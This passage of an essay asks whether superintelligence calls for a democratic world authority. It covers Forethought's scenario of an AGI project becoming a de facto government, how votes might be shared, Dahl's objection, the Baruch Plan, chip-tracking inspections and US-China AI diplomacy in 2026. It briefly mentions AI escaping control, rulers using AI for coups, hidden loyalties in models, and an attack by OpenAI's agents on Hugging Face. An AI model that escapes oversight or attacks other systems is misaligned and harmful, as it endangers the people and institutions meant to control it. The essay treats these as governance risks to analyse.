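If the United States won the race, remained a democracy and treated other countries well, foreigners would have little to complain about under the outlier and race arguments. They would still have reason to complain under the accountability argument, because their safety would depend on elections in which they couldn't vote.

In *The World Will Have Democracy, or the World Will Have a King*, Austin Mackell makes this argument about the existing American presidency. His essay isn't about AI, and it appears on the website of the World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for a democratic world federation. He expects the president to keep gaining power over the world unless global institutions become democratic. In 2016, he pressed the political analyst Shadi Hamid on why the United States should be able to ignore the United Nations, and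 Hamid admitted he was presuming that Americans would elect reasonable people.

Mackell presents a choice between world democracy and world dictatorship, but this leaves out the world we have now, in which several powers limit one another. The United States can't give orders to China or Russia, for example. But if one country had a decisive strategic advantage, the others could no longer limit it, and Mackell's choice would look much more realistic.

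The bombing of German cities suggests that democracies treat people much worse when those people can't remove the government, so it matters whether foreigners can vote. But other protections are possible. If nobody built superintelligence, there would be no need for a vote on how to use it. If several countries had it, people might be able to rely on their own governments to defend them. If one country had it but couldn't yet defy the others, a treaty could require that country to get their consent before using it militarily.

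Binding international control can provide all these protections. The accountability argument requires a world government only if a single overwhelming power will exist anyway and treaties can't restrain it. The people subject to that power would then need some way to remove whoever commanded it. Of the three arguments, only this one gives a direct reason for the authority to be democratic, since a benevolent superpower could in principle stop both the outlier and the race.

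The people who would have to give up the most control are the least willing to do so. Mackell cites a survey in which 55% of Americans rejected even a democratic world government limited to global issues, whereas Hanson puts worldwide support for such a proposal at about 72%. States would more readily accept a world authority in which governments held the votes, but people living under autocracies would have no voice in it.

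## Who would control a world authority, and could it be democratic?

A world government could come about without anyone founding one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what might happen once a company, a country or a group of countries builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Competitors might soon catch up, leaving little changed. The AI might escape control, or governments might manage the technology together. But AGI might also lead quickly to superintelligence, and the project that built it might in effect become a world government. The project would then have authority over states whether or not anyone had voted for it, and the important question would be who controlled it.

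### How a project could turn into a government

Forethought assumes that alignment works. Somebody then has to choose the principles the AI follows, settle cases the principles don't cover, and approve changes. The obvious candidate is the governing board of the project building the AI, which would therefore control the AI and any later systems the project built. If those systems improved very quickly, the project might gain a decisive strategic advantage before anybody could stop it. Forethought imagines it automating more than 99% of the economy, building an army, disarming other powers without bloodshed and sabotaging rival projects. The board could still give power back, for example by publishing the AI for anyone to use, but nobody could force it to.

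How likely an AI project is to end up ruling the world depends on how fast AI improves, how long it keeps improving at that pace, how much the project can do without outside suppliers, and who runs it. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to do so, because its own government has far more force and can take it over. No one at home can take over a government's own project, but foreign governments could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips until they got a copy of the AI. These threats would be less effective against a group of countries with more military power and control of the whole chip supply chain.

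Forethought concludes that a project with this potential should have six features:

- A government leads it, because nobody designed company boards to hold political power, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore his board.
- Several governments share control, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian.
- The members are democracies, and the project doesn't try to represent the whole world.
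- The terms are temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after some years, when people will have thought more about the problem and can use AI to help.
- Each country has a fixed share of the votes, and larger countries have larger shares.
- Countries outside the project receive major benefits and credible promises that it won't violate their sovereignty. They then have less reason to steal the AI, cut corners on safety or attack.

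Forethought holds these views weakly. It published them as unfinished work that it doesn't plan to continue, and it claims only that the prospect of an accidental world government makes each feature more desirable. Other considerations could outweigh that. For example, governments face fewer checks than companies, so a government-led project might concentrate power even more. Outsiders would also have the least ability to restrain a project run by several governments, so its internal rules would matter a great deal.

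The precedent for temporary terms is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began under an interim agreement in 1964. The United States started with about 61% of the votes and accepted a much smaller share in the permanent agreement. But the United States was giving up control of a satellite network, which it couldn't have used to defeat another country's army. A government that benefited from the temporary rules for a superintelligence might refuse to renegotiate them, and other countries would find it much harder to make that government keep its word.

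### Can several governments restrain one another?

Forethought argues for shared control with a simple calculation. Suppose the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses at any given time. If one leader runs the project, there is a 20% chance of an attempt to make it autocratic. If *n* leaders would have to cooperate in the attempt, the chance is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16% for four leaders.

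That is the chance that four particular leaders all have such impulses. On a board of seven that decides by simple majority, any four members can carry a vote, and the chance that at least four have such impulses is about 3.3%. This is about twenty times as high, though still far below the 20% chance for a single leader. The calculation also assumes that the leaders' impulses are independent, but democracies often decline at the same time, as many are doing now.

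The most important factor is how many governments would have to cooperate in practice to control the AI, whatever the voting rules. If all the data centres were in Texas, an American president could ignore the board and control the AI alone. The coalition could spread the computers so that no member had enough to run the AI by itself, and require electronic keys from several governments to change the AI's instructions. It could instead give every member a complete copy, which might preserve a balance of power but would let each leader misuse his own copy. Countries that make essential chip-making equipment, such as the Netherlands, would have some leverage at first, but they would lose it once the AI could design and run factories that didn't need their equipment.

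A coalition of democracies also has to decide what happens when a member stops being one. Forethought names the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia as likely members, and notes that V-Dem classifies all eight as democracies. But V-Dem has since reported a sharp fall in the American legislature's power to restrain the president. If the United States stopped being a democracy, the other seven could hardly expel it, because it would have built the AI and would house most of the computers.

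### Should the coalition leave countries out?

Forethought's least controversial reason for leaving countries out is that the United States would have to give up a lot of power to a global democracy. If other countries insisted on one, the United States might build superintelligence alone, and the result could be close to autocracy.

Forethought also thinks the world would gain fairly little from representing everyone. Going from hundreds of millions of represented people to 8 billion multiplies the number by only ten or so, whereas going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies it by 100 million. Forethought wants the people in charge to hold a variety of moral views, so that at least some of them are thoughtful and they have to compromise. Even if every living person were represented, most of the beings with an interest in these decisions, such as animals, possible digital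 minds and people not yet born, would have no vote.

Counting people is a poor way to measure how varied their views are. The eight likely members have about 750 million people, roughly 9% of humanity, but none of them is in Africa or Latin America, and none has a Muslim or Hindu majority. The calculation also leaves out accountability. British voters held many different moral views in the 1940s, but their government still bombed German cities.

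Forethought's most controversial argument is that global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarianism. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, 31% did.

The list of countries and the question match a 2023 survey, but the 64% doesn't match the published result. Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) gives a median of 31% across all 24 countries, ranging from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. The 31% for the likely members is plausible, since The Independent's *Nearly one-third of Americans support autocracy, poll finds* gives 32% for the United States and 37% for the United Kingdom on the same measure.

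Forethought doesn't explain how it got 64%, but it may have weighted the countries by population. India has about 40% of the combined population of the 24, so its 85% would raise the average a lot. Weighting by population would be reasonable if every person in the world had a vote, but the gap would be much smaller if each country had one vote. Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (2024) gives separate figures for support for a strong leader who can ignore parliament and the courts. The median is 26% for all 24 countries and 23% for Forethought's eight.

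These answers are also weak evidence of how people would vote in a world election. In India, 67% approved of a strong leader, but 79% approved of representative democracy, so at least 46% approved of both. The survey didn't cover China.

A better argument for leaving countries out is that if every government could vote in a world body, some of the rulers most likely to misuse superintelligence would help decide how to use it. By V-Dem's count, autocrats would have a narrow majority if each country had one vote, and about three-quarters of the votes if votes were allocated by population.

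A coalition of democracies avoids this problem, but it leaves most of humanity relying on the coalition's promises. Outsiders too weak to resist the coalition couldn't punish it for breaking them. They would have more reason to trust a promise if the coalition made it before gaining an overwhelming lead and let their inspectors check that developers had trained the AI to respect it. China, which has nuclear weapons, might still not believe the promise.

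### Parliaments and assemblies for the whole world

The main alternatives would include everyone. In a world federation, states would give some powers to a world government and keep the rest, much as American states do. In *A World Parliament*, Leinen and Bummel (2024) trace this idea back to ancient times and propose their own version, with a two-chamber legislature, an executive and a constitutional court. They also discuss AI and autonomous weapons as dangers that make world law necessary.

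One chamber of such a legislature would represent people and the other would represent states. If a law needed a majority in both, the most populous countries couldn't impose it on all the others, and many tiny countries couldn't impose it on most of the world's people.

Leinen and Bummel would start with a parliamentary assembly at the United Nations that would gain powers and democratic legitimacy over time, as the European Parliament did. The European Parliament began in 1952 as a consultative assembly of national parliamentarians, held its first direct elections in 1979 and now shares in making European law. Under the usual plan for a UN assembly, national parliaments would at first choose some of their own members to serve in it.

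A global citizens' assembly would bring together ordinary people chosen by lottery, give them time and information, and ask for their judgment. In *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation*, Chowdhury says that such discussions can change people's minds and reduce polarisation but have been hard to run on a large scale. He thinks language models could help by summarising arguments and showing where people agree. Stanford University's online platform has already used AI to moderate national discussions among hundreds of people, including forums on AI policy in Taiwan.

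An assembly of 1,000 people chosen by lottery from the world's population would have about 40 Americans and about 175 members each from India and China. A lottery has one advantage against misuse, which is that a malevolent person can't campaign for a seat. But a member from an autocracy might fear punishment at home for voting the wrong way, so the votes would have to be secret. The assembly could also be easy to manipulate if the people it was supposed to oversee owned the AI that summarised its discussions. Chowdhury wants public ownership standards and open governance for these tools because they could otherwise reinforce existing concentrations of power.

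The four designs put the AI in different hands:

| Design | Who votes | What they vote on | Who commands the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies | Member governments, with fixed shares | The AI's principles and any changes to them | The project's board |
| World federation | Representatives of people and of states, in separate chambers | World laws in the fields that states hand over | Probably a world executive, under world courts |
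| UN parliamentary assembly | National parliamentarians at first, perhaps directly elected members later | Advice at first, perhaps binding rules later | Whoever had it before |
| Global citizens' assembly | People chosen by lottery | Recommendations, or principles for the AI to follow | Whoever had it before |

Only the coalition and the federation would take command of the AI. A UN assembly or a citizens' assembly could publish rules, but the government or company running the AI could ignore them. Either body could still be useful alongside a coalition. For example, the coalition might agree that its AI would refuse certain kinds of orders unless a citizens' assembly approved them. The coalition would have to build in that condition before any one member could block it.

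### How many votes should each country have?

If every country had one vote, people in small countries would have far more say than people in large ones. Iceland has about 390,000 people and the United States about 340 million, so an Icelander would have nearly 900 times as much voting power as an American. About 60 of the UN's 193 members are small enough that their people would have at least 100 times as much as an American, though Forethought puts the number at around 100. The 97 least populous members would form a bare majority with less than 5% of the world's people.

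With one vote per person, India and China would together have about 35% of the votes and the United States about 4%. The US government would be very unlikely to accept that. The European Parliament uses a compromise in which larger countries have more seats but fewer per person. Germany has 96 seats and Malta has 6, so a Maltese voter has roughly nine times as much representation as a German voter.

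Superintelligence could make voting by population unworkable, because a country might be able to create new citizens. These could be digital minds, meaning conscious AI systems or computer copies of human minds, if people decided that such beings deserved a vote. Suppose a bloc starts with 10% of the votes and doubles its voters every year by creating digital citizens, while the number of other voters stays the same. The bloc would have 47% of all votes after three years and 64% after four.

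The same thing could happen inside a country. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, say that a democracy would then have three unattractive options: deny equal votes to digital minds even if they were equivalent to humans in every way that matters, restrict the creation of new voters, or accept that political power would go to whoever was able and willing to pay for the most copies.

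One form of unequal voting they describe would make votes hereditary. Anyone who created a new person, whether a child or a digital copy, would split their vote with that person, so each family's total would stay the same. If a woman with one vote made 99 copies of herself, each of the 100 would have a hundredth of a vote. Nobody could gain voting power by having children or copying themselves, but someone from a large family would have less say than someone from a small one.

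Forethought's fixed voting shares apply the same idea to countries. They stop a country from gaining votes through rapid growth, but Forethought acknowledges that they could become very unfair if populations changed a lot. The UN Security Council has kept the same five permanent seats since 1945, partly because each of the five can veto a change. That is one reason to make the shares temporary, although the countries that gained most from the old shares would have the most reason to keep them.

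The number of votes needed for a decision can matter as much as each country's share. In the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, the United States has about 16.5% of the votes. The most important decisions need 85%, so the United States can block them alone. To prevent misuse, a project could require a large majority for a dangerous order, such as deploying an army, and let a small minority stop one. This would protect outsiders only if some members were willing to veto orders that would harm them. Requiring a large majority would also slow the project's response to a real attack.

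### Dahl's objection

In a 1999 essay, *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?*, the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that they are not democratic and are unlikely to become so. He pointed out that even in established democracies, ordinary citizens have little influence over foreign policy, because the issues are remote and complicated and voters usually leave them to a small elite. An international body would be even more remote. Even with better voting rules, citizens would need parties that competed across borders to control it, and a public debate in which people in different countries discussed the same choices. National leaders have little reason to create either.

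Dahl also thought that size was a problem. As a political unit grows, each citizen's vote counts for less and officials make more of the decisions. A larger population is usually more diverse, so people disagree more about what would be good for everyone, and the losing side may be less willing to accept the result. He preferred to describe international organisations as systems in which bureaucrats and political leaders bargain. He thought countries might still be right to join them, since they might be useful enough to justify the loss of democracy, but he wanted people to take that loss into account.

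This criticism applies to Forethought's coalition as well as to a world parliament. A Dutch voter would help elect the parliament that supports her government. The government would appoint a delegate, who would have a small share of the votes on a board supervising the people who run the AI. The voter could do very little about a decision she disliked. In Forethought's calculation, the protection comes from heads of government opposing one another. Voters matter mainly because they can replace their own head of government, so such a coalition would be only as democratic as its members.

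India is a good counterexample to the argument that the world is too large for democracy. It has more than 1.4 billion people and many languages, and each member of its lower house represents about 2.7 million of them. A world parliament of 700 members would have one for every 11.7 million people, which is worse but not absurdly so. Leinen and Bummel call world democracy the third democratic transformation. The second took democracy from city assemblies to national parliaments, and people could have made much the same objection then. However, India had a national independence movement and a shared government before its first general election, and the world has neither.

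Another reply is that democratic control matters more when people can't escape the effects of a decision. Nobody could opt out of a world run by superintelligence the way a country can leave a trade agreement. Erman and Furendal (2025) say in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that AI should arguably be under democratic control because it affects everyone. This supports giving people a say, but it can't show that the necessary institutions would work. Dahl could agree that everyone deserves a say and still doubt that a world parliament would provide it.

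Erman and Furendal ask what people should govern democratically, who should have a say and how. They think the answers depend on why we value democracy. Bostrom and colleagues mention three possible reasons: political participation brings more information into decisions, makes sure that decisions reflect many people's interests, and may be good in itself. They suggest that superintelligence could weaken the first two, since it might know more than all the voters together and might predict what they want without asking them.

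If we value democracy mainly as a protection against misuse, a well-informed AI is no substitute for it, because a ruler could order the AI to ignore what people want. By that standard, a world authority also wouldn't have to be as democratic as Dahl demanded. People wouldn't have to debate every decision together, as long as they could find out about serious abuses and remove those responsible. The European Parliament can vote to dismiss the European Commission, the European Union's executive, and in 1999 the whole Commission resigned when it expected to lose such a vote. But the Commission had no army and depended on national governments to carry out its decisions, whereas commissioners with an obedient superintelligence could have stayed in office.

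## Could a democratic world government be set up in time?

A world authority can prevent misuse only if it is working before any ruler controls a superintelligence powerful enough to defy it. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, there is very little time. Slower forecasts allow more time, but the founders would face the same obstacles. Leading states would have to give up power, many states are not democracies, new institutions take years or decades to build, and somebody would have to find and stop secret projects. Diplomats faced versions of all these problems in 1946, when the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control.

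### The Baruch Plan

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American offer to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to the plants that made the explosive material. It would license and inspect less dangerous work, such as medical research. Once this system was running, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and share what it knew with the authority. Countries that cheated would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

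Baruch started from a report by a group of officials and scientists that included Oppenheimer. They thought inspections alone would fail, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to prove what its owner intended. If the authority alone were allowed to own such plants, finding one owned by a country would be enough to prove that the country was cheating. The same idea could work for AI. If an international body alone were allowed to own very large computing clusters, inspectors who found one owned by a government wouldn't need to know what it was being used to train.

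Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors when the United States still had bombs, while Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

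The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The commission reported in 1948 that it had reached an impasse. Each side had reason to mistrust the other. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the negotiations. Historians still disagree about whether better terms could have produced a deal.

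An agreement to control superintelligence would be easier to reach in some ways than one to control nuclear weapons. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so an early agreement wouldn't leave one side with a finished weapon while the other disarmed. A Chinese superintelligence that escaped control would also threaten China's rulers, whereas Stalin had no reason to fear that his own bombs would overthrow him.

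Other things would be harder than in 1946. The atomic bomb had little commercial value, but AI is already a huge industry. Trump has said he is open to "reasonable" rules, though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. The United States, then as now the leading power, proposed international control in 1946 but is its main opponent in 2026.

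### Giving up a lead

Frudd reports that Trump also said "whoever wins SI wins", using his abbreviation for "super intelligence". Someone who believes this will see little point in sharing control. The best reply is that a country might sensibly prefer a guaranteed share of power to a gamble on having all of it.

Suppose two countries are racing to control superintelligence. Full control is worth 1, and the race has a 25% chance of ending in a disaster worth 0 to everybody. Otherwise one country wins full control, and the leader has an 80% chance of being the winner. The leader can then expect 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 from racing, and its rival can expect 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. Both would do better under an authority that gave the leader 70% of the control and the rival 30%.

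Overconfidence can make this bargain impossible. If the leader thinks its chance of winning is 90% and the rival thinks its own chance is 50%, they expect 0.675 and 0.375 from racing. These add up to more than 1, so no division of control would satisfy both. The United States and China may be in a similar situation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

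In the same example, raising the chance of disaster from 25% to 30% would lower the two expectations to 0.63 and 0.35, and a deal would just become possible again. The numbers are invented, but persuading both governments of a shared danger might help an agreement as much as any change in who leads. The example assumes that each country would keep to the agreed division, which neither side believed in 1946. Like the trust dilemma, it also ignores any difference between a country's interests and its ruler's.

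### States that are not democracies

A union of democracies would have to give up its principle of admitting only democracies to let China in, but if it ignored China, it would leave the most likely rival project unmonitored. China could take far too long to become a democracy, and Davenport's evidence that transitions tend to increase repression is a reason not to rush one.

A more practical answer is to ask less of the members. Russell and Einstein were both willing to include a dictatorship in an authority that controlled only weapons. Democracies and dictatorships have complied with demanding agreements with each other. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles between them and let each other's inspectors visit their bases. The treaty lasted until 2019.

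A coalition of democracies could therefore govern its own AI by democratic rules and sign a treaty with China on limits that both would observe. This is roughly what Bengio had in mind. Such a treaty might protect other countries from China's rulers, but it would not protect Chinese citizens from them. It would also be a bargain between governments, which is far from a democratic world government. The sooner people want an authority that covers China, the less they can insist on how its members govern themselves.

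### Fast institutions and strong ones

Governments can create international institutions quickly. They have usually done so by leaving the strongest states free to ignore them.

| Institution | Formal talks began | Began work | Power over the strongest states |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | 1919 | 1920 | Decisions generally needed unanimity, and the United States never joined |
| United Nations | 1944 | 1945 | Any of the five permanent members can veto action against itself |
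| International Atomic Energy Agency | 1954 | 1957 | The recognised nuclear powers choose which of their sites to open |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | 1980 | 1997 | It inspects American, Russian and Chinese sites, but it can't use force |

The chemical weapons body comes closest to what an AI authority would need, and it took 17 years to set up. A narrower authority that only licensed and inspected the largest AI training runs might be quicker, because it wouldn't need a parliament or a tax system. Governments might set it up in about three years, as they did with the atomic agency. They could make it democratic later, as European governments did with the European Parliament, although its first direct elections came only after 27 years.

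This is a good plan if superintelligence is twenty years away. If it is two or three years away, governments might just manage to set up the inspectorate, but the democratic part would come too late to affect who controlled the first superintelligence. An unelected inspectorate could still help prevent misuse, but people who think only a democratic authority is safe could not rely on it.

### Finding a secret project

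An AI authority would probably begin by tracking chips. Training an advanced model takes many thousands of specialised chips, usually in data centres that use as much electricity as a town or city. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Inspectors could therefore register chips at the factory and later check that they were where their owners claimed, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium.

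They would also need to know what the chips were doing. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and that its owner keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would then pick chips at random and check that the snapshots matched the record. If a secret run used 1% of all registered chips, inspectors who examined 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one from that run, since the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

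The sampling does not work for unregistered chips. Companies have already sold millions of advanced chips without any international register, and smugglers have moved some of them past American export controls. The snapshots would also have to be secure against a government that has the chips and can take them apart, and nobody has shown that this is possible.

Better training methods could make the problem worse. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year. After three years, about 3,700 chips would be enough, and a government could hide that many in a warehouse. The authority would have to keep lowering the number of chips that triggers an inspection, and would end up inspecting thousands of ordinary businesses.

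Inspectors also can't tell whose orders an AI follows by counting chips. A ruler could use a licensed, fully inspected data centre to plan a coup. To detect singular or secret loyalties, inspectors would have to study the model and its training data, which governments and companies guard closely. A thief could also steal a finished model on a few hard drives, but would still need many chips to run it on a large scale, so tracking chips would limit what the thief could do with it.

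If inspectors find a secret project, somebody still has to stop it. In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. If other countries couldn't stop a poor and isolated state in fourteen years, they might do even worse against a nuclear power in a few months. With early detection, they could at least prepare, and a government might not start a project if it knew that inspectors would probably find it.

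### What people say they would accept

Public opinion is less hostile to world government than many scholars have assumed. The figures that Mackell and Hanson cite come from the same survey experiment. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. They randomly divided the respondents into groups and asked each group about a different version of world government.

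One group read about a world government with no further description. Another read about a democratic one, which would represent people worldwide through free and fair elections or other kinds of participation. A third read about one with the right and power to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. Other groups read about combinations of these, or about a world government that would deal with the coronavirus pandemic. Respondents chose one of six answers ranging from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral option.

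| Version of world government | Support, counting each country equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Limited to global issues such as the pandemic | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues such as the pandemic | 72% | 74% |

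Because each respondent read a randomly chosen version, the descriptions must have caused most of the differences between the groups. The pandemic figures are harder to compare with the rest, since Ghassim and Pauli collected them only in the ten countries they surveyed in 2021.

The United States was the only country where most people opposed the democratic version limited to global issues. There, 55% opposed it, and 70% opposed a world government when the question didn't describe one. Support for the democratic version was next lowest in Russia, at 56%, and Argentina, at 58%. It was between 75% and 82% in India, Egypt, Kenya and four other countries. People in richer, freer and more powerful countries were generally less enthusiastic, and Ghassim and Pauli suggest that Americans may fear losing their country's privileged position. They also point out that other surveys found majorities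 of Americans in favour of "global democracy" or of a supranational organisation with binding powers, so some of the opposition may be to the words "world government".

These results suggest that a politician outside the United States could propose a democratic world authority without immediately losing public support. But they are a poor guide to how people would vote on a real one. Of the 69% who supported the democratic and limited version, more than a third only "somewhat" supported it. The question didn't mention taxes, foreign inspectors or losing a vote to other countries, and none of the versions mentioned AI. Support can also disappear during a campaign. Polls early in 2005 showed a clear majority of French voters in favour of a European constitution, but in May 55% voted against it.

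Public support also matters less where the public doesn't decide whether to join. About 71% of Chinese respondents supported the democratic and limited version, but they can't vote for a government that would join it. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could reject one even if public opinion changed. Ghassim says in Oxford DPIR's *New research finds overwhelming worldwide public support for a democratic global government* that there is "a long way to go" before anyone establishes such a government.

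### The diplomacy of 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but neither has accepted any outside authority over its projects. They held a first dialogue during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical.

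The September announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom (*ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerted the other. McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the present relationship allows.

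Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

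Even a binding version of this rule would do little to prevent misuse by rulers. It would require a human to approve an attack, and a dictator with a robot army could give that approval. The rule addresses accidents and runaway systems, which both governments have reason to fear.

The two countries continued to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. The two leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

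The United Nations has the widest membership, and its Security Council can already issue orders binding on every member state. On 23 September, the Council heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else, according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for common standards for testing models, international reporting of serious incidents, and a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

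Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Britain and France wanted international action and China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, while the United States opposed a global regulator. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that nobody can effectively regulate a technology they don't yet fully understand, according to the Hungarian outlet 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026). This is a reasonable objection to detailed technical rules, but a weaker one to inspections, which are one way to learn more about the technology.

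The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In the same debate, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council order, so the Council can't bind either country against its will. China's support for global rules is largely untested, because American opposition has kept anyone from asking China to admit inspectors.

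The General Assembly set up two other bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who write reports on AI's risks and opportunities without recommending particular policies. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others exchange views. Its first meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can give anyone orders, and both deal only with non-military AI, so they don't cover the robot armies that would be most useful in a coup. The panel could still matter if its reports gave Washington and Beijing a shared view of the danger, since disagreement about the odds can prevent a bargain.

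Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and for countries to cooperate globally. Although it came from a company, the essay asked more of governments than most of them were asking of one another. Anthropic committed itself to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Like the auditors under the White House Accord, these evaluators would have no power over a president. Only global cooperation could restrain states, and companies can't bring it about by themselves.

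### Waiting for a disaster

Some people reply that a crisis could make governments accept what they now refuse. Ghassim and Pauli note that governments founded the League of Nations after the First World War, the United Nations after the Second, and the International Criminal Court after the atrocities in Rwanda and Yugoslavia. Several advocates of world government have concluded that it may take a global disaster to create one.

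A crisis can speed up international action, but it seems to help most when the strongest states have to give up little power. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council ordered every country to make financing terrorism a crime. That order was aimed at terrorists, and no permanent member had to give up any power. Hiroshima frightened governments at least as much, and the Baruch Plan still failed. The coronavirus killed millions of people, yet governments did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and it expressly denies the World Health Organization any power to order lockdowns or vaccinations.

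An AI disaster would also have to be bad enough to change the minds of leaders in Washington and Beijing, and happen while governments could still stop the most advanced projects. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a warning of this sort, and over the following months it helped produce promises from companies and talk of an incident channel. If the first real disaster is a ruler's successful coup using superintelligence, there may be nobody left outside his control who can respond.

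A disaster caused by a runaway AI could make misuse easier, because frightened governments might hand all advanced AI to a few officials. Their choice would depend partly on which plans were ready. American officials had been planning a new world organisation since early in the Second World War, so delegates at San Francisco in 1945 could finish the UN Charter in two months. Lawyers could likewise draft an AI treaty now, ready for when governments want one. But chip registration can't wait, because inspectors would have great difficulty finding chips that nobody recorded when they left the factory.

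## Would a world government be a greater danger than the one it prevents?

An authority able to stop every government from misusing superintelligence could also misuse it, and no other government would be strong enough to resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* calls this the tyranny argument. The argument applies even to an authority that begins as a democracy, because its founders can't choose who will run it fifty years later.

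### Kant's warning

Immanuel Kant wanted to end war, but in the 1790s he argued that separate states, even at risk of war with one another, were better than one power that had absorbed the rest. *Kant on the despotic danger of a world state* examines his reason, which was that "laws progressively lose their vigor" as a government's territory grows. The result would be a "soulless despotism" that eventually collapsed into anarchy. In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant wrote that peace should come from a balance between powers that compete vigorously, not from weakening them all.

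Scholars disagree about exactly what Kant feared. Kleingeld (2004), in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, ties his warning to a world state created by force. On that reading, Kant would have condemned Russell's plan to threaten the Soviet Union with war, but might not have objected to a federation that states joined freely. *Kant on the despotic danger of a world state* replies that Kant thought ordinary states usually began in violence too, so a violent founding can't by itself make a state despotic.

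Kant thought a world state's laws would weaken with distance, but he wrote when orders took weeks to reach a distant province and officials there could ignore them. A government with superintelligence could watch every province at once, so its laws might be as strong at the edges as at the centre. That would address his worry about weak laws, but it would also remove his reason for expecting a world despotism to eventually fall apart.

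### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

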